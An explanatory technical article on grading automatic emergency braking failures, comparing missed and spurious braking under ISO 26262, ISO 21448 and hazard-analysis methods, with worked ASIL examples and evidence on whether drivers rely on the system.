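# Grading failures of automatic emergency braking: missed braking, spurious braking and the comparison with an unassisted car

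## What automatic emergency braking does and how its failures are graded

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It is a form of driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible for driving. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built for the American market in 2022 had AEB, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes it compulsory. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, that vehicles with AEB have 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes.

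AEB can fail to brake when it should, or brake when it should not. Suppose a driver travelling at 72 km/h looks down at a phone while the traffic ahead stops. The AEB does not brake, and the car hits the last vehicle in the queue. In the opposite failure, a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway with another car 20 metres, or 0.6 seconds, behind it. The AEB brakes hard although the road ahead is empty, and the car behind hits it.

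A missed intervention is a failure to brake for an imminent collision, or braking that comes too late or too weakly. A spurious intervention is braking when no collision is imminent, which the press calls phantom braking and engineers often call a false positive. Assessors usually grade missed interventions low and spurious ones high, mainly because of how these two crashes compare with what would have happened in a car without AEB. The inattentive driver would still have hit the queue at the same speed, but the motorway crash would not have happened. This is a good reason, but it rests on assumptions, above all that the driver who hit the queue would have been just as inattentive without AEB.

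### From the sensors to the brakes

Most AEB systems detect objects ahead with a radar, a camera or both. Radar measures the distance and relative speed of whatever reflects its signal, while a camera is better at telling a pedestrian from a signpost. Software then turns the signals into a list of objects. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage low-level perception and notes that it also helps to predict the car's path from its position, speed and trajectory. If an object lies in that path, the system calculates how soon the car will reach it.

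If a car travelling at speed *v* is a distance *d* from a stationary object, the time to collision is *d*/*v*, and the constant deceleration needed to stop just in time is *v*²/(2*d*). A car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 50 metres to go has 2.5 seconds left and needs to slow at 4 m/s². At 25 metres it has 1.25 seconds left and needs 8 m/s², which is close to what tyres can deliver on a dry road. By then the sensors have gathered better evidence and the driver has had a chance to brake or steer, but there is almost no room left to avoid the crash. Designers have to choose a moment somewhere in between, and choosing an earlier one reduces missed interventions but increases spurious ones.

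Automatic emergency braking usually works in stages. *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions*, a product page from the supplier Bosch, describes one such sequence for speeds above 30 km/h. When the gap to the vehicle ahead becomes critically short, the system readies the brakes. It warns the driver with a sound, a light or both, then with a brief, noticeable jerk of the brakes. It then brakes partially to reduce speed and give the driver more time. If the driver presses the pedal too gently, the system calculates the deceleration needed and adds the missing brake pressure. If the driver still does nothing and the system determines that a collision is unavoidable, it can brake fully, though the car may still crash at a lower speed.

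NHTSA counts the warning, the automatic braking and the extra force added to the driver's own braking as parts of one AEB system, but the grade of a failure depends heavily on which part fails. A needless warning tone is annoying, while needless full braking at motorway speed can injure someone. If the automatic braking never comes on, a driver who has heard the warning is better able to cope than one who has heard nothing.

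UN Regulation 152, in the copy hosted by the industry portal MarkLines, defines emergency braking as a demand that the system sends to the vehicle's service brakes, which the driver operates with the pedal. A car can therefore fail to slow down even when its AEB has worked correctly. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for NHTSA, counts it as unsafe behaviour when a brake controller does not supply the extra pressure that another system, such as automatic braking, requests.

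UN Regulation 131, the equivalent text for buses and heavy goods vehicles on EUR-Lex, lets the driver override the system at any time during the warning or the braking, for instance by steering or flooring the accelerator. The driver also remains responsible for watching the road. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* warns owners not to depend on AEB to avoid collisions, and says it may not work in conditions such as heavy rain, snow, dense fog, strong sunlight, darkness and on curved roads. It adds that the system should not activate in normal driving.

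That division of labour makes the two failures differ even more. When AEB fails to brake for a stopped car, a responsible driver should already be braking. When it brakes for no reason, the driver can override it if there is time, but the person in the car behind cannot.

### Faults, and systems that work as built

The driver behind sees the same brake lights whether or not a component fault caused the spurious braking, but engineers work under different standards to prevent the two cases. In one car, a fault in an electronic control unit might corrupt a value and trigger a braking request. In another, every component might work as built, but the radar picks up a strong echo from a metal plate in the road and the software mistakes it for a stopped vehicle.

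ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the corrupted value. It deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard defines a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. If the car behaves as its designers intended, there is therefore no malfunction to analyse, even if the design is inadequate.

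The metal plate case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF. Its introduction describes systems that rely on sensing their surroundings and can behave hazardously even when they have no faults. This can happen when a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, exposes an incomplete specification or a technical limit on performance. The standard is especially meant for certain functions, including emergency intervention systems. It excludes older ones, such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods of design and testing.

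The border is partly a convention. ISO accepts that an inadequate specification could be regarded as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the subjects apart because the remedies differ. The convention matters a lot in practice for AEB, because the system can misread a scene when no part is broken, and only ISO 26262 assigns the grade that most people in the industry mean when they ask how safety-critical something is.

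### Severity, exposure and controllability

That grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. A rating of QM, for quality management, is below A and means that ordinary engineering discipline is enough. Higher ASILs set stricter requirements for design, testing and hardware. Schildbach gives the permissible rate of dangerous random hardware failures as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D, and 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and C.

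Engineers grade these failures using a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm here means injury or damage to health, so a dented bumper does not count. Under ISO 26262, the hazard has to come from malfunctioning behaviour; *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 changes the definition to emphasise dangerous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. A hazard can be graded only in a particular operational situation. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, explain that the combination of the two is a hazardous event. For example, the hazard of unintended braking produces one hazardous event on a motorway with another vehicle close behind and a different one in an empty car park, and the two will get very different grades.

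Each hazardous event receives three ratings, whose classes Becker and colleagues reproduce from the standard:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
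| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

One way to assign severity is with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to rank injuries from 1 to 6. An event is S3 if it has more than a 10 percent chance of causing an injury at level 5 or 6. It is S2 if it doesn't meet the S3 threshold but has more than a 10 percent chance of causing an injury at level 3 or above.

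Exposure rates how often the car is in a given situation, not how often the system fails. In their brake study, Becker and colleagues gave E4 to hard braking in heavy traffic at medium speed, because it could take up more than 10 percent of driving time, and E2 to an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking.

Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. This matters for AEB because the person who has to react to spurious braking is often in another car.

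The standard gives the result in a table of 36 cells, but Schildbach states a rule that produces the same result: if no rating is zero, add the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. If any rating is zero, no ASIL is assigned. Of the 36 combinations, one (S3, E4 and C3) gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A and eighteen give QM.

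The consultancy Kugler Maag describes headlights going out in the dark on a winding country road as a hazardous event. An assessor might rate severity S3, because the car could leave the road at speed and hit a tree; exposure E3, because ordinary drivers meet dark, winding roads fairly regularly but don't spend most of their time on them; and controllability C2, because most drivers, though not all, would manage to brake and hold the road from memory. The total is 8, which gives ASIL B. On a lit town street, the same failure might rate S2, E4 and C1, a total of 7, which gives ASIL A. The assessor has to keep the worst grade found for a hazard, so the safety goal, the top-level requirement that follows from the analysis, gets ASIL B.

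A colleague who thought the country-road case uncontrollable would have rated it C3 and arrived at ASIL C. The analysts in the study by Becker and colleagues had a similar disagreement about the controllability of unintended propulsion, and under the sum a difference of one class generally moves the grade by one level. Stolte and colleagues had some data for their exposure ratings but took severity and controllability entirely from expert opinion. An ASIL is therefore better read as a structured judgement than as a measurement. Stolte and colleagues also remark that companies normally keep these analyses confidential, so outsiders seldom see how a grade was reached.

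A fault rated QM can still cause harm. Severity and controllability of 1 give QM at every level of exposure, so a fault that causes minor injuries in an everyday situation needs no ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that teams too often treat QM as a reason to stop analysing a hazard. In their example, a car wrongly lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. They rated this S2 and C2 but still classed the safety goal as QM because the driver remains responsible for control. Adding the ratings gives QM for S2 and C2 only if exposure is E2 or lower, so the driver's responsibility cannot justify QM by itself unless it has already lowered one of the ratings. Their wider point is better supported, since ISO 21448 calls for a further look at the risk of any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, whatever its ASIL.

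*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation that performs inadequately without having a fault, also uses the S, E and C classes. It then requires acceptance criteria, such as a maximum crash rate for each severity class. The result is a limit that the function has to meet, without a letter grade.

### The unassisted baseline

None of the three ratings depends on what would have happened if the car had not had the function. For many parts of a car, that comparison would not be useful. Becker and colleagues gave ASIL D to both unintended and insufficient deceleration of the ordinary brakes. Nobody drives a car without brakes, and every driver counts on them, so braking too little is as serious as braking unintentionally.

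AEB is different because millions of people drive cars without it. A driver whose AEB misses an obstacle still has a working brake pedal, unlike a driver whose brakes have failed, although in both cases a bystander would see a car fail to slow down for the one in front. Becker and colleagues allow for this kind of difference when they note that the same hazard can have different ASILs in different systems. Their example is unintended yaw, an unwanted turning of the car, which may rate lower when a brake failure causes it because the driver can still steer.

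AEB is therefore measured against the unassisted baseline, which is the risk that the same driver would face on the same roads in the same car without AEB. The driver, roads and car must be the same because differences in any of them also affect risk. For example, comparing cars that have AEB with all cars that lack it also compares new cars with old ones. If drivers look away more often because they trust AEB, a missed intervention can leave them worse off than they would have been without the system.

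ISO 21448 contains related ideas. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for deciding whether a remaining risk is tolerable. Under one, a new system must be, overall, at least as good as what it replaces. Under another, positive risk balance, the benefits must outweigh any new risks. Both use totals, and a total can improve while the risk to some people rises. AEB mostly protects the people in the car and those in front of it. A spurious intervention poses the greatest risk to the driver behind, who may own a car without AEB and gain little from the AEB in the car ahead, so the comparison has to include that driver's risk.

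## Listing the ways the system can fail

The analysis starts with a list of possible failures, because engineers cannot grade a failure they have not thought of. ISO 26262 does not prescribe a way to make this list. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies two methods to AEB and eight other driver-assistance systems for city buses, then merges the results. The simpler of the two is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry.

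### Guide words for one function

In a HAZOP, an analyst combines something the system should do with guide words, such as "late" or "more", to think of ways it could go wrong. The method's standard, IEC 61882, suggests eleven words and lets analysts adapt them. In the bus study, Becker and colleagues used seven, which cover functions that are missing, too strong, too weak, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. The guide word for direction suits steering better than braking, and none of the seven clearly covers timing, which is critical for AEB. In their study of ordinary brakes, Becker and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by widening "intermittent" to include wrong timing.

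The table below applies eight words to a single function, "brake when a collision is imminent".

| Guide word | What AEB does | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends no braking request | The car keeps its speed until the driver brakes or it hits the obstacle |
| Late | Requests braking after the right moment | The car slows, but may still hit the obstacle |
| Too little | Requests less braking than the car needs | The car slows, but may still hit the obstacle |
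| Interrupted | Starts braking, stops, and perhaps starts again | The car slows in bursts and loses stopping distance |
| Unwanted | Brakes when no collision is imminent | The car slows suddenly on a clear road, and the car behind may hit it |
| Too much | Brakes harder than the situation requires | The car behind has less room to stop, and people on board may fall or hit something |
| Too long | Keeps braking after the danger has passed | The car slows too far, or stops in moving traffic |
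| Not released | Never withdraws its request | The car stays still, or drags its brakes, until someone intervenes |

Braking too early is unwanted if no collision is imminent yet. Braking late or too little can lead to a wide range of outcomes. In the earlier example, the car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 25 metres to go and needs to slow at 8 m/s². If AEB starts braking at that rate 0.3 seconds late, the car has covered 6 of those metres and hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. If AEB starts on time but brakes at only 4 m/s², the car hits at about 51 km/h. Both are missed interventions, but without braking the car would have hit at 72 km/h.

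Whether braking is too hard depends partly on who is on board. The bus study cites early research in which standing passengers who faced forward without support lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g, or about 1.3 m/s². A bus that brakes several times harder than that for a real obstacle could injure its passengers even though AEB worked as intended. People in cars normally wear seat belts, so hard braking in a car is a greater danger to whoever is behind.

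### Failures outside the braking function

Analysts can use guide words to find failures only in the functions they have listed. For the AEB on a bus, Becker and colleagues listed six functions: switching the system on, detecting objects and pedestrians, warning the driver to brake, requesting braking, detecting faults and warning the driver about them, and telling the driver that the system is inactive. Applying seven guide words to six functions gives 42 combinations. Some combinations produce no hazard and others can produce several malfunctions, and the analysts identified 25 malfunctions that could lead to a hazard. Examining only the braking request would have missed many of them.

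One of the easiest failures to miss is when AEB stops working without the driver being notified. For example, the radar may fail without a warning light coming on, and the car behaves normally until it needs to brake by itself. The opposite error is a false fault message, when AEB works but the dashboard reports a fault. This is mostly harmless at first, but a driver who sees many false messages may start to ignore real ones.

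AEB could also keep braking when the driver tries to override it. Suppose it starts braking as the car crosses a junction, and the driver presses the accelerator hard to avoid a lorry coming from the side. If the braking continues, the driver cannot get out of the way. The initial braking may have been correct because a car had stopped ahead, so an analyst who looks only for unwanted braking could overlook this failure.

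The AEB in the bus study can also stop the engine or motor from driving the wheels. If it does so for no reason, a vehicle can lose power in fast traffic without braking. Becker and colleagues therefore include loss of propulsion among the hazards of AEB.

Finally, a fault in AEB might impair the driver's own ability to brake. AEB on the bus can request less brake torque as well as more. If the brake controller acted on a request for less while the driver was pressing the pedal, the vehicle would slow less than the driver wanted. The system can also pre-charge the brakes, building up some pressure in advance. If it never released that pressure, the brakes might drag and overheat.

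These faults are easy to miss when the work is split between two analyses. In the study of ordinary brakes, Becker and colleagues assumed that other systems, such as collision avoidance, send correct requests. In the bus study, they assumed that the ordinary brakes respond to the driver. Both assumptions are sensible because they keep the work manageable, but together they leave out an AEB fault that weakens the driver's braking. A manufacturer has to make one team responsible for analysing that fault.

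### Sorting the list against the unassisted baseline

With the extra failures added, the list is long enough to need some order. One useful way to sort it is by how each failure compares with the unassisted baseline:

| Group | Failures | Compared with the unassisted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost and driver told | AEB is off and the driver gets a correct message; AEB works but the driver gets a false fault message | About the same risk, if the driver notices the message |
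| Function lost silently | No braking, late braking or too little braking, with no message | The same risk or less, unless the driver has come to rely on AEB |
| Action that adds danger | Unwanted, excessive, prolonged or unreleased braking; refused override; needless loss of propulsion | More risk, often for people outside the car |
| Damage to ordinary braking | The car responds too weakly or too late to the brake pedal | More risk whenever the driver brakes |

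These groups organize the list and show where an assessor should look hardest. For example, a silent loss of AEB needs evidence about whether drivers rely on the system, which hardly matters for damage to the brakes. ISO 26262 does not prescribe the groups, and putting a failure in one does not grade it.

Some failures fit more than one category, depending on the situation. Interrupted braking is a partial silent loss if the car ahead has stopped, but on a clear road each burst is an unwanted braking event. A false fault message leaves the driver about as safe as in a car without AEB, unless the driver reacts by stopping somewhere dangerous. It is better to enter such a failure twice, once for each situation, than to argue about where it belongs.

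### Three methods applied to the same failure

HAZOP produces the list of failures but gives fairly little information about how each could happen. Engineers use other methods to find the causes, and the differences are easiest to see in one example, AEB braking hard on an empty motorway.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer takes each component in turn, asks how it could fail, and traces the effect up to the whole vehicle. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a software defect in the component that determines brake pressure. The defect causes false braking, which could lead to a crash between two cars. The paper scores severity, probability of occurrence and detectability from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the scores, giving a number between 1 and 125. Unlike an ASIL, this number depends on how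 likely the failure is. FMEA is good at covering every component, but it considers only one cause at a time.

A fault tree starts instead from the failure and works back to its causes. The engineer writes "AEB brakes hard with no collision imminent" at the top and repeatedly asks how that could happen. Either the AEB sends a false braking request or the brake controller brakes without any request. A false request might come from a false obstacle, a wrong distance or a corrupted message. The engineer joins alternative causes with "or" and causes that must occur together with "and".

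These joints also let us estimate probabilities. Suppose that radar and camera each report a false obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with some confusing object, and that AEB brakes only when both agree. If the errors are independent, AEB will brake wrongly in 1 of every million encounters. If each sensor also overlooks 1 real obstacle in 1,000, AEB will miss about 2 in 1,000, because either sensor can prevent braking. Requiring agreement therefore puts an "and" joint in the tree for spurious braking and an "or" joint in the tree for missed braking. The one-in-a-million estimate does not hold if the errors have a common cause, such as heavy rain.

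System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the commands a controller gives. Analysts ask in which circumstances it would be unsafe to give a command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. In the motorway example, the unsafe control action is a request to brake when nothing is in the vehicle's path. The analysts then look for reasons the controller might make this request. One possible reason is that its model of the road is wrong, which can happen even when every component is working.

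For each AEB command to change the brake torque, the bus study combines four states of the path ahead, three speed ranges, and whether the driver is pressing each of two pedals, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 situations. Applying six guide words to each situation gives 288 cases per command. Across eight AEB commands, Becker and colleagues found 60 unsafe control actions and 81 scenarios that could cause them. HAZOP found 25 malfunctions, but the two methods count different things, so these totals don't show that STPA found more dangers.

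Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA more directly by applying FMEA to a collision avoidance system that had already been analysed with STPA. The two methods gave similar results. This is only one case, but it counts against the claim by some STPA supporters that STPA finds every cause other techniques find, and more. Sun and Li (2021) considered four methods for AEB in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* and discussed combining them. A combination seems sensible for AEB, with HAZOP for a first list, STPA for interactions with the driver and other systems, and FMEA and fault trees for the hardware and for combined causes.

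### The Waterloo analysis

The fullest published example of STPA on AEB alone is *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019), which comes largely from the University of Waterloo in Canada. It studies a Level 4 car, which drives itself under certain conditions without needing a driver to take over. The team had planned an ordinary hazard analysis and risk assessment, but they had read about STPA being used on much larger systems and wanted to see whether it would work on a small one.

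They began with three kinds of accident: the car hits something mobile, it hits something immobile, or it injures its passengers without a collision. Sudden braking can cause such injuries, so they listed excessive deceleration as a separate hazard. They originally had a category for stationary objects, but dropped it when they realised that the wind could roll a stationary dustbin into the road.

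The main command in Sharma and colleagues' analysis is the braking force, from 0 to 100 percent. AEB should act once the car is closer to an object than a certain distance, which depends on speed and road conditions. Sharma and colleagues found the expected unsafe control actions, such as no braking within that distance or too little force. One cause is that the software wrongly predicts another road user's path. It may then calculate that the two paths will stay apart, and not brake. A performance problem in image processing could produce this error. Delayed sensor information can also keep the brakes on after the danger has gone, which matches the "not released" row of the HAZOP table.

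They also included deliberate attacks. Someone who feeds the car a false speed signal can cause the same unsafe braking as a broken speed sensor, so the team saw little sense in reporting safety and security separately. They searched for causes by combining four parts of the control loop, four ways for information to be wrong (missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed) and four reasons, including component failure and false signals from an attacker, which gave 64 combinations to check. They had also written twelve detailed scenarios, but the causes began to repeat after three, so they kept only the basic ones.

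The team used the resulting requirements to look for gaps in an existing vehicle design, but the paper's main results are lessons about the method. STPA gave the team no systematic way to identify accidents and hazards, so they still relied on brainstorming. Assumptions also leave a residual risk. The team assumed, for example, that sensors were properly maintained and that predicted paths were available to the AEB.

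The paper's list of failures applies to ordinary cars better than its view of the consequences does. A driverless car has no unassisted baseline like the one for AEB, because nobody is there to brake when the system does not. The paper's three example hazards also leave out the vehicle behind. The bus study has a similar gap at this stage. Its 48 situations cover the path ahead, the speed and the driver's pedals, and the analysts consider other traffic only when they choose situations for grading. An analyst who follows either example should include a vehicle close behind from the start.

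### How one cause produces opposite failures

The same fault can appear in several places on the list. Molloy and McDermid (2022) show this in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* by applying HAZOP to what the sensors report instead of what the brakes do. They adapt the guide words so that "no" means the system fails to identify something relevant, "as well as" means it identifies something that is not there, and "other than" means it misclassifies an object. They also add "intermittent" for objects that the system sees, loses and sees again.

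An error at one stage of the system can cause a different kind of error at a later stage. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid describe how the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg and discarded its record of her movement each time. As a result, it identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

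A HAZOP of a radar-based AEB examines errors in four signals: the distance to the vehicle ahead, its relative speed, and the car's own speed and acceleration. The final worksheet shows that AEB brakes early or late depending on the direction of the error. For example, if AEB should brake 25 metres from a stopped car but the radar reports distances 20 percent too long, AEB will brake at 20.8 metres. At 20 m/s, the car must then decelerate at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than most tyres can manage. If the radar reports distances 20 percent too short, AEB will brake at 31 metres, perhaps when the driver is about to steer around the stopped car. An earlier worksheet in the same paper reverses these two effects, so it helps to check a HAZOP against a few numbers.

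Engineers can also test such errors in simulation. In *Functional Safety for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, Allegra (2018) injected faults into the relative distance and relative speed signals of a simulated AEB system, first separately and then together.

A misaligned radar is a more awkward case because the same misalignment can cause both missed and spurious braking. Suppose a minor parking bump turns the radar 3 degrees to the right, but the software still assumes that it points straight ahead. At 60 metres, every object will seem about 3.1 metres (60 × tan 3°) too far to the left, which is almost the width of a lane. A stopped car directly ahead will seem to be in the lane to the left, so AEB will not brake. If the road ahead is clear but there is a queue in the lane to the right, the queue will seem to be directly ahead,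 and AEB will brake for it.

Adjusting how readily AEB brakes would not fix this, because a less sensitive setting would reduce braking for the queue but make the car even less likely to brake for real obstacles. The analyst has to list the misaligned radar as a cause of both missed and spurious braking. If assessors give those failures different grades, the measures that detect the misalignment have to meet the higher grade.

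## Grading a missed intervention

The argument for giving a missed intervention QM or a low ASIL has four premises:

1. The danger exists without AEB. A queue of stopped cars is just as dangerous to a car that never had the system.
2. The driver keeps every means of avoiding the danger. The pedal, the steering and the ordinary brakes work as they would in a car without AEB.
3. The driver uses those means as well as before, by watching the road as carefully, keeping the same distance and braking as early.
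4. Other road users behave as they would around a car without AEB.

If all four are true, everyone faces the same risk as with an unassisted car. The driver was responsible for braking and the car only failed to correct the driver's mistake, so the failure removes a benefit without adding a hazard.

Each premise can be checked. If adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, helped bring the car into danger, the danger is not independent of automation. Engineers can check whether the driver is able to brake without AEB by switching it off on a test track and pressing the pedal. Evidence about how drivers behave is harder to get, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

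Some evidence also counts against the premise about other road users. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020) describes two simulator experiments, one with experienced drivers and one with novices, in which participants drove a car without driver assistance through intersections. They protected themselves less when they believed that an approaching car had AEB. If people do this on real roads, a missed intervention could injure someone who pulled out only because they expected the other car to brake. Drivers can rarely tell whether an approaching car has AEB, but they may start to assume it does as the system becomes standard.

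The ratings do not include a comparison with an unassisted car, so an assessor has to express even a sound argument based on that comparison through severity, exposure or controllability. Controllability is the natural choice because a driver who is watching the road can brake. In the bus study, Becker and colleagues note that ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is fit to drive and properly trained. They write that C2 could mean that 90 to 99 percent of drivers can avert the harm, and C3 that fewer than 90 percent can. In their view, a trained bus driver could justify C2 where an average car driver would get C3.

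With S3 and E4, a missed intervention is still rated ASIL B rather than QM even if the driver can easily brake (C1), because the total is 8. To avoid an ASIL, the assessor has to choose C0 (controllable in general) or find a lower severity or exposure.

### A simulated driver who never brakes

Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, graded a missed intervention using a vehicle simulator. Their software model combined adaptive cruise control with AEB. They disabled the system without warning, and their simulated driver never braked, so nothing else could prevent a crash.

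They ran twelve scenarios from published tests. Seven came from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. Two came from an American programme for testing adaptive cruise control, and three from European Union rules for lorries and buses. They rated severity by the difference in speed between the two vehicles at impact: S0 below 21 km/h, S1 from 21, S2 from 26 and S3 from 36. They rated controllability by the time between the start of the dangerous situation and the crash. Less than 3 seconds gave C3, 3 to 4 seconds gave C2, and anything longer gave C1. They gave every scenario the highest exposure class, E4, because they considered all of them common and that class needs no statistics to support it.

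The Euro NCAP scenarios produced these grades:

| Scenario | Speed difference at impact | Time to crash | Ratings | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, approached at 50 km/h | 42 km/h | 8.9 s | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| Stationary car, approached at 80 km/h | 74 km/h | 5.7 s | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| Slower car ahead | 21 km/h | 28 s | S1, E4, C1 | QM |
| Car 40 m ahead brakes at 2 m/s² | 42 km/h | 7 s | S3, E4, C1 | B |
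| Car 40 m ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | 44 km/h | 4.3 s | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes at 2 m/s² | 22 km/h | 3.8 s | S1, E4, C2 | A |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 km/h | 1.0 s | S3, E4, C3 | D |

Three of the other five scenarios received ASIL B and two received QM. Sini and Violante then assigned ASIL B to the safety goal that AEB brakes for obstacles in front of the vehicle.

ISO 26262 requires the worst grade, which here is D. Sini and Violante set that result aside because they regarded following at 12 metres as misuse. The driver would have to press the accelerator to get so close, they argued, and a normal AEB would not then overrule the driver. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that a working AEB avoided the crash in every scenario. They also say themselves that the analysis has to cover foreseeable misuse. (The 1.0 second looks too short, since a gap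 of 12 metres takes 2 seconds to close when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², but the rating would be C3 either way.)

Sini and Violante's treatment of the driver matters more, because they describe someone who relies on AEB and does not watch the other vehicle, yet they give C1 whenever the crash is at least 4 seconds away. Those 4 seconds help only a driver who is watching. A driver who relies on AEB will notice the failure, if at all, when the car should have braked and has not. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 31 metres to stop. If AEB should have started braking at that distance, the driver has 1.4 seconds left, which is C3 by Sini and Violante's own threshold.

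If C3 applied to all twelve scenarios, eight would be ASIL D, three would be ASIL B, and one would have no ASIL because nobody would be hurt. The simulator made the impact speeds more objective, as Sini and Violante intended, but they could not use it to determine which driver to assume.

### One event, two drivers

In their scenario, a car approaches a stationary one at 80 km/h, starting 120 metres away, and its AEB fails to brake. The same failure has different outcomes depending on the driver. An attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 33 metres before braking and can stop in the remaining 87 metres by braking at 2.8 m/s², which is fairly gentle. A driver who does not react hits the stationary car at close to full speed.

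| | Attentive driver | Driver who does not react |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Grade | ASIL B | ASIL D |

An assessor who thinks that practically any attentive driver would stop could choose C0, which gives no ASIL. One failed radar could therefore be graded anywhere from no ASIL to ASIL D.

Neither column describes a missed intervention well. An attentive driver brakes long before a collision is imminent, so a failure of AEB makes no difference. Attentive drivers therefore make missed interventions rare but not controllable, because AEB is needed only when the driver has not braked enough. The other column errs in the opposite direction, because its exposure class, E4, reflects how often drivers approach traffic, and drivers fail to react in very few of those approaches.

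Treating the inattention as part of the situation is more accurate. Controllability is then C3, and exposure depends on how often drivers approach stopped traffic without noticing it. If exposure is E1, the total is 7 and the grade is ASIL A, while E2 gives ASIL B. The grade then depends on a frequency that analysts can try to measure. They can abuse this method by dividing situations so finely that each one becomes rare, so they should describe the situations for spurious braking at the same level of detail.

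This method gives a low grade but not QM, unless the crash is less severe than S3. The baseline argument would allow QM even at S3, because the inattentive driver would have crashed anyway. An assessor who wants QM for that reason should state it openly rather than choose a generous controllability rating to reach the same result.

Under this method, if drivers look away more often because they rely on AEB, exposure rises, and the grade can rise with it.

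### Do drivers rely on AEB?

Some of the best recent data come from trucks. *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025) used tens of thousands of records from Volvo and Renault trucks in France and Germany, which stored six seconds of data whenever AEB braked. Drivers were already braking before the collision warning in about 77 percent of cases. The system progressed to full emergency braking in only about 5 percent of cases, and in 98 percent of those the driver had started braking first. Most of these drivers were clearly not relying on AEB to brake for them.

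Schindler and colleagues then examined 56 cases in which the driver had not braked before full emergency braking began. Nine drivers (16 percent) never braked during the recording. The average gap to the vehicle ahead was 0.92 seconds, and in 54 percent of cases it was under one second. The 12-metre gap that Sini and Violante set aside as misuse is 0.86 seconds at 50 km/h, which would have been typical of these cases.

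Reliance on AEB could explain the short gaps and the lack of braking, but so could distraction or tiredness. The trucks recorded no video of the driver, and the study had no comparison group without AEB, so it cannot show whether the same people would have driven differently in an unassisted truck. Car drivers may also behave differently from professional truck drivers. Schindler and colleagues cite a field study of 2,000 passenger vehicles in which the driver was already slowing down in 33 percent of the selected events and did not brake at all in 48 percent. Some of those drivers may have seen that they did not need to brake, for instance because the car ahead was turning off.

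Interviews give a better idea of what drivers are thinking. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about the assistance systems in their cars. One said that her husband drove at 120 km/h on rural roads with a limit of 100 because he knew that the collision alarm and automatic braking would intervene. Another used adaptive cruise control when tired, believing it would react faster. By contrast, one driver kept further back to avoid setting off the collision warning.

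These interviews show that reliance happens, but not how often. Some participants had hardly used their systems, and the clearest example involving automatic braking is one person's account of another's driving. The earlier studies that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios review conflict. Drivers with anti-lock brakes followed more closely in one study, and drivers with an adaptive collision warning left smaller margins in another, but a study of adaptive cruise control found no significant change in speed or following distance.

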